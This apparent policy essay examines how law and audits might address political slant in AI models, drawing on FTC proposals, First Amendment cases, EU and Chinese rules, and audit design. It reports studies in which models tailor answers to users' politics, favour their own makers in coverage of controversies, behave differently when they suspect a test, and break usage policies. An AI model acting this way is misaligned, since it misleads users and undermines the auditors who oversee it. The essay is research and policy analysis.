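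In 2004, activists asked the FTC to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". The agency's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, refused because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka and colleagues argue that AI companies' claims of accuracy or neutrality raise the same problem. They compare such claims to a 1922 encyclopedia's promise of "scholarly impartiality".

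That comparison applies to vague slogans but not to everything AI companies publish. OpenAI's estimate of how often ChatGPT's replies show political bias and Anthropic's scores for even-handedness are statistical claims. If a company invented such a figure, the FTC could prove the deception from the company's own records without deciding which answers were neutral.

Under the purchasing rules, a company may have to promise neutrality to win a federal contract, and the FTC might then treat that promise as a claim to consumers. Szóka and colleagues argue that the commission could not rely on a promise the government had pressured the company to make.

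Szóka and colleagues would leave the problem to consumers, who can compare several assistants and choose the one they prefer. Competition lets people switch from a slanted assistant if they notice the slant, but only about half did in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

The FTC also suggests that federal law overrides state laws that require deception. Its main example is a Colorado statute on AI and discrimination. A developer who fears liability under that law might adjust a system that ranks rental housing applicants so that different racial groups get similar scores, and the FTC might consider the adjustment deceptive if it is hidden. But Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, recognizes that a company could obey Colorado's law and also disclose the adjustment. He argues that letting disclosure cure deception undermines the claim that state and federal law conflict, though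 he approves of the distinction between deliberate steering and technical error.

### Is an assistant a radio station or a newspaper?

The First Amendment limits what the government can require of speakers. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to make broadcasters air replies because frequencies are scarce. In *Tornillo*, it rejected the cost of starting a newspaper as a reason to make newspapers print replies.

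Assistants are much closer to newspapers on this point, because the main barrier to entry is the cost of training a leading model. Concentration in the AI market is a reason to enforce competition law, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF acknowledge, but it is a weak constitutional basis for an impartiality mandate.

The three groups imagine an agency telling newspapers that they had implicitly promised readers the truth. A newspaper that put ideology ahead of accuracy would have to change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. Almost nobody would accept that as ordinary consumer protection, and the groups argue that an AI model deserves the same freedom as a newspaper.

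*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) strengthens their argument. Texas and Florida had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, partly because state politicians thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". Under that reasoning, a law requiring every assistant to be politically neutral would probably be struck down.

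But *Moody* doesn't settle how the First Amendment applies to assistants. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, and the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice if a platform's owners let an AI model decide which posts are hateful. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. The ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI models are protected expression and others are not.

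A developer's claim to protection is strongest when it has decided how its assistant should handle political questions and written those decisions down, as Anthropic has in Claude's constitution. The claim is weaker for a slant that the developer neither wanted nor knew about. Users also have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist political material mailed from abroad, so a court might protect people's access to an assistant's answers without deciding whether the assistant or its developer is speaking.

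### Which disclosures the law might allow

Disclosure rules are easier to defend than neutrality rules, but the Constitution also limits what the government can make companies say. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 decision about a lawyer's advertising, the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". In a 2018 case about pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court refused to apply that lenient standard to a required notice that mentioned abortion.

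The disclosure in the FTC's proposal is vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it goes beyond facts. A company would have to state that its system puts certain aims ahead of what users want, and dispel the idea that the system is meant to give the best possible answer. But a developer may sincerely believe its approach to fairness produces better answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the required statement to a forced profession of belief. The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is regulating misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

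Critics also see signs that the FTC is targeting one side's views. The agency's examples of hidden aims include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices". The three groups warn that a later administration could use the same power against models whose answers on vaccines or climate science it disliked.

The three groups do support some disclosure, and they make a better case for it than the FTC does. They suggest the government could require companies to publish standardized model cards or their system prompts. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it would not force a company to adopt the government's description of its politics. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts.

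The disclosures that are easiest to defend in court may not reveal much about slant. An assistant with an even-handed system prompt can still have a slant from its training. Test results would reveal more, but the three groups concede that existing benchmarks are too unreliable for the government to require. Tests of the same assistants disagree with each other, which supports that view.

The form of the disclosure also matters. A permanent notice that an assistant doesn't aim for the best answer might make people resist its accurate answers as well as its slanted ones. Some warnings had this effect in experiments.

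### Government as customer

The government has more freedom when it buys AI than when it regulates it. It can ask for a neutral assistant just as it can hire a speechwriter to express its own views. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the FTC's proposal, accept that the executive order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

That freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that American groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what the money paid for but could not use the grant to control what the groups said outside the funded work. By the same logic, an agency could insist on a neutral version of ChatGPT for its staff but probably could not make OpenAI promise to keep the public version neutral.

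The federal and public versions may be hard to keep separate. A company can easily write a different system prompt for federal employees, but training a separate model is expensive. Because the order covers how developers build their models, some developers may change the model everyone uses in order to remain eligible for federal contracts. The public would then get a government-approved idea of neutrality, although no law required it. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened, since companies also have commercial reasons to make their assistants less slanted.

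### Europe's transparency duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI on the public market, but it doesn't require assistants to be neutral or companies to disclose their assistants' political slant. Companies must design their assistants so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

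These duties can help people recognize a fake video or an automated news site. They do very little about a slanted assistant, because a company can satisfy them without disclosing its politics. In the British experiment on persuasive chatbots, a notice of this kind had almost no effect.

The AI Act also sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those *intended* to influence elections or how people vote. A campaign's persuasion bot could fall into this category, but a general-purpose assistant with an accidental slant normally would not.

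### China's required values

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that serve the public to uphold a political viewpoint, "core socialist values". The rules also ban content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

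A 2024 technical standard requires each company to prepare at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first group and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse every political question.

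Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. Chinese law probably accounts for much of this difference, though the companies also trained their models on different text.

The American order resembles China's rules in that each government names ideas it disapproves of. But the order applies to government purchases, permits some disclosed viewpoints and leaves companies free to sell other models to the public. Chinese companies can't avoid the required values by disclosing that their models lack them.

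Governments can also influence assistants without regulating them. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and traced part of the effect in China to state media in the training text. An American agency can ask a vendor which changes it made to comply with Chinese law, but the answer would not reveal a slant the model learned from Chinese state media.

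## Which media safeguards carry over to assistants

Assistants meet few of the conditions that media safeguards depend on. Britain can enforce impartiality on television because a channel needs a licence, anyone can watch its programmes, a recording stays the same after the broadcast, and Ofcom doesn't work for the channel. A partisan press needs no regulator, but it serves readers well only if each paper's politics stay fairly constant, rivals are easy to find, readers can switch, and some readers come across the other side's reporting.

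| Condition | Older medium | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Television | Missing in most countries, though government contracts do a similar job |
| Output that everyone can see | Television | Missing, because each reply is private |
| Fixed text | Television | Missing, because replies vary by run, user and release |
| Independent referee | Television | Possible, but mostly missing so far |
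| Stable viewpoint | Partisan press | Weak, because many assistants adapt to the user |
| Visible rivals | Partisan press | Many assistants, but few with distinct politics |
| Easy switching | Partisan press | Easy at first, harder once an assistant knows the user |
| Contact with the other side | Partisan press | Mostly missing |

### Private replies that change

Outside China, a company rarely needs a government's permission to launch an assistant. The Digital Services Act, which Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) describe in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, is the nearest European equivalent to a broadcasting regulator's powers. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to public debate, and companies that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But it covers a language model only when the model is part of such a service.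 Kuenzler and Schmid conclude that European law often deals with slant only as a by-product of rules about safety and illegal content.

A legislature could create a licence for assistants, but it couldn't make their replies public without exposing users' conversations. A user who gets an unfair answer about the death penalty can send a regulator a screenshot, but the screenshot can't show the answers other users got.

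An assistant's replies vary even when nothing about the user changes. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had one model draw out another's opinions in conversation, then repeated the exercise with the same settings. The verdict on the assistant's opinion differed between the two runs in 31 of 148 cases, or about a fifth.

Memory of earlier conversations also makes answers differ more between users. Just before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party with memory on, a shift too small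 to detect by reading one reply. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized.

New releases also change the replies. Grok's newer release stopped accommodating liberals, but its average position on abortion moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 out of 10 when Timoneda counted refusals as neutral. Timoneda could compare the two releases only because he had saved conversations with the older one, which is no longer available. British channels must keep recordings of their programmes, but developers generally have no similar duty to keep old models.

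Agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, which leaves users even less to judge. An agent might choose the articles for a morning briefing or write to a member of Congress, and a later correction can't recall a letter already sent. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of whether 16 models broke their makers' usage policies. The rate of forbidden actions ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. The tests concerned legal compliance, not politics, but they suggest that an audit should examine what an agent does as well as what it writes.

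### From complaints to a sampling audit

A regulator of assistants would have to rely less on complaints and more on sampling audits. The regulator would put many questions to an assistant, grade the replies and look for differences too large to be due to chance. It could still use complaints to decide where to look.

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant adapts its account of the death penalty to the user. The auditor sets up some test users who have mentioned supporting the penalty and others who have mentioned opposing it, and gives each group a random selection of questions. It then counts how often the reply puts the case for the penalty first. If the assistant ignores the user's opinion, this should happen equally often in both groups, say half the time. The auditor wants to be able to detect a gap of 5 percentage points, such as 52.5% against 47.5%. The number of replies it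 needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no result when about half the results are yes.

| Gap to detect | Replies needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
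| 1 point | about 39,200 |

A 5-point gap near 50% equals 0.10 standard deviations, the same size as the shift towards the user's party in the Princeton study, so an auditor has good reason to look for effects this small. The Princeton researchers needed only 160 people because each person asked several questions and served as their own comparison, which removed many of the differences between people.

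The formula also holds only if each reply is independent evidence. If the auditor put 157 questions to each group ten times, and replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the requirement would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 5,800 replies per group. Writing more questions is therefore usually better than repeating a few. Asking both groups the same questions would also help, because differences between questions would largely cancel out.

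An audit of six assistants on 20 issues would make 120 such comparisons and need about 377,000 replies, even if every reply were independent. If every assistant were even-handed, about six comparisons would still look slanted by chance. The regulator would have to set a stricter threshold or retest suspicious results with new questions before finding a breach.

At two minutes each, grading 377,000 replies by hand would take more than 12,000 hours. In a study reported by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded just over 3,000 answers to news questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That sample is large enough to estimate how common errors are, but it is only about the size needed for one 5-point comparison, so it is too small to compare many assistants on many issues.

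### Who writes the test and who marks it

OpenAI writes and grades its own test of the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that staff wrote with help from AI models and then reviewed. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, so the grader's own replies scored highest. That doesn't prove favouritism, but an outside grader would remove the doubt. OpenAI published the prompts, so outsiders can check the test, but a developer could also train a model on the questions.

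An outside auditor can influence the replies too. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was likely to be asking them standard survey questions, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. In 75% of cases, the models also predicted that this person would want the answer that Democrats favour. An auditor who relies on such questions may therefore learn how an assistant answers academics. Questions taken from users' conversations and asked through ordinary accounts would be more realistic. Campaigners on each side could also contribute questions, because they know which omissions to look for.

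Using AI graders from two companies, as Timoneda and the Princeton researchers did, protects against one company's bias but not a bias that both graders share. The scores from Timoneda's two graders correlated at 0.92 with each other but at only 0.74 with a human's. An auditor should therefore have people from both sides grade a random sample, and should publish how often the AI graders agreed with them. A BBC/EBU toolkit's list of faults, such as refusing legitimate questions and sounding overconfident, could help different graders apply the same standard.

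A developer could also improve only the behaviour that the test measures. In Timoneda's conversations, DeepSeek refused to take a position in about three-quarters of its answers to direct questions about abortion. But its replies had already begun to shift towards users' views while they were still describing them. By the last of these exchanges, its replies averaged 2.9 out of 10 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones, where 10 means that abortion should be legal in all cases. A test that graded only the final answers would have recorded mostly refusals.

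Training on published questions is easier to catch. If an assistant passes 95% of them but only 80% of new questions of the same kind, testing it on about 75 published and 75 new questions would normally be enough to detect the difference. If the two pass rates are similar, training on the test may have made the model more balanced in general, which would be a good result.

### Viewpoints that follow the user

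The *Daily Telegraph* prints the same articles for a Labour voter as for a Conservative one. An assistant with a declared viewpoint might not be so consistent. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that models can adapt to a user's political identity even when the user hasn't given an opinion. A "conservative" assistant might therefore give liberal users much less conservative answers, and they would get a poor idea of what other users were reading.

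Competition might not produce assistants with stable viewpoints either. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) reports that models learning from politically different audiences can move apart, as newspapers do, but that a single model can also learn to give each side different answers. One assistant could then serve both sides without either seeing the other's answers. One small model, Mistral-7B, learned to answer about 19% to 24% of test questions differently depending on whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican. Another, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so on only 3% to 4%.

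Opening a rival assistant takes seconds, but switching for good is harder once an assistant has stored details about a user's work, family and habits. The rivals may also be too similar to provide much of a check. In the Swedish study by Chalmers University of Technology, only Grok differed clearly from the other five.

Newspaper readers sometimes see the other side's front pages in a shop or hear about them on the radio. Assistants could provide more of this contact by citing outlets from both sides, but remembering details about a user can reduce it. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the midterms. For each question, the models could use the same ten articles, including three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. One remembered sentence saying that the user liked a publisher made that publisher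 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A sentence identifying the user as a Republican moved the citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect.

People who like the *Telegraph* haven't necessarily asked their assistant to favour it, and they may not learn that a cited source is partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarizes an audit of 168 election answers by NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites. Almost half cited partisan sites that look like local newspapers, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

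### The maker's own controversies

A newspaper's owner may want to bury a story that has little to do with left and right, as the *Denver Post*'s co-owner did with the Teapot Dome leases. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They ran a preregistered experiment on 21 models, three from each of seven AI companies, using 206 negative news stories about those companies. They made 25 kinds of request, such as asking a model to summarize the article, judge whether its author was fair or advise whether to boycott the company. AI judges scored the tone, content and completeness of each reply from 1 to 5, without being told which model had written it.

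Some companies' scandals may be worse than others', and some models may be more favourable about everything. Finke and Casper allowed for both when they estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to that company. Suppose scores run from 0 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable), and Grok averages 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on stories about other companies. If the other companies' models average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same stories, Grok's average is 0.10 higher for xAI while theirs is 0.05 lower, so Grok's partiality is 0.15.

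| Company | Estimated partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The figure for xAI equals about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale, and the figure for OpenAI equals about 0.14 points. One reply from Grok 4.3 concerned a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The reply included the phrase "No changes needed" and praise for xAI's transparency and speed in fixing the problem.

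The judges showed no sign of favouring their makers, and the results barely changed when Finke and Casper allowed for stories that broke after a model's training data ended. But the method compares each company's models with everyone else's, so it can't show whether Grok is too favourable to xAI or the other models are too critical of it.

The study also can't show what caused the partiality. A company might train its models to protect its reputation deliberately, or it might do so by accident, for example by training them on text its employees wrote. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop this goal by itself. The cause matters legally because the FTC's proposal and the executive order's neutrality principle target deliberate steering. At each of the four companies with clear partiality, the newest model had the lowest estimated partiality or tied for it, but OpenAI's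 newest model differed from GPT-4o by only 0.001. Some models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Claude models mentioned that they might be being tested in at least 23 replies.

Knowing who made an assistant might alert users to this kind of slant, which a political label wouldn't reveal. Claude sometimes told users that Anthropic had made it and that they should therefore be sceptical of its answer. Finke and Casper suggest that developers train models to disclose such conflicts, and that journalists use models from more than one company. The second suggestion applies the newspaper remedy of consulting a rival with a different owner, and in this case users at least know which company to avoid.

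### Four designs that restore some of the conditions

An assistant could be impartial by default and let users choose another perspective. Users would know about the slant because they had asked for it, and an auditor could test the default that everyone else gets. This would be easy to build, since assistants already write one-sided arguments on request. The main risk is that a user's choice continues to influence later answers. One of Hagar's memories described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms. With that memory, 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory, up from 24%, though citing an article isn't the same as endorsing it. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. Showing the chosen perspective on the screen and ending it with the conversation should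 reduce the risk. The evidence for an impartial default is better, because Democrats and Republicans both gave unslanted answers the highest ratings in the study described in *AI's Political Architecture*.

In another design, the developer publishes a specification and outsiders check the assistant against it. The replies still vary, but the auditor has a fixed text to judge them by. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *SpecEval*, turned more than 100 statements from developers' specifications into test prompts for 16 models. Even when each developer's own model was the judge, the models' consistency in following their makers' rules differed by up to 20% between companies. The rules themselves can also be unclear, and an auditor can't fairly fail a model for breaking a rule that has two reasonable readings. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 queries that put principles in these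 documents in conflict, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities.

Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they ensure this. That would mean testing every release and giving outsiders enough access to verify the results. Developers would still write the specifications, so the check could show that a model follows its specification but not that the specification is fair. It would therefore work as well for an openly conservative assistant as for an impartial one.

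Putting several competing assistants in one interface would restore visible rivals, easy switching and exposure to opposing views. Quora's app Poe already offers models from several companies, though users have to choose to compare them. Answering every question several times costs more and gives people more to read, and whoever runs the interface decides which assistants appear and in what order. A cheaper version has one assistant present several characters with different views. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) favour such designs in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* but note that the characters usually share one underlying model. The characters would probably all reflect that model's gaps and its maker's interests, so comparing four Grok characters would be a poor way to learn about xAI, which makes Grok.

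There is little direct evidence that people would benefit, because researchers have mostly tested such systems with automated measures or expert ratings rather than with ordinary users. The experiment that paid Fox viewers to watch CNN suggests that comparing sources can correct beliefs, but most participants stopped watching CNN once the payments ended. A shared interface would at least remove the effort of finding a second source. When Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on the same post, for example, the user would see both.

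A public-service assistant could operate alongside commercial ones, with a legal duty of impartiality and an independent regulator. It could keep its old versions for auditors and, with users' consent, publish samples of its replies. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* includes a call for a "quality-assured, Europe-based AI". Switzerland built part of such a service in 2025, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with openly documented training data. Apertus is mainly a base for others to build on, and it has no equivalent of the BBC's charter.

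Training a leading model would be very expensive for a public broadcaster. Starting from a company's open-weight model would be much cheaper, but the assistant could inherit that model's slant. The European Broadcasting Union's study shows that commercial assistants often get the news wrong, but it does not show that a public assistant would do better, and the broadcasters who ran it compete with assistants for audiences. A government could also capture a public assistant, as the Law and Justice party captured Polish public television. Commercial rivals would limit the damage if people used them too.
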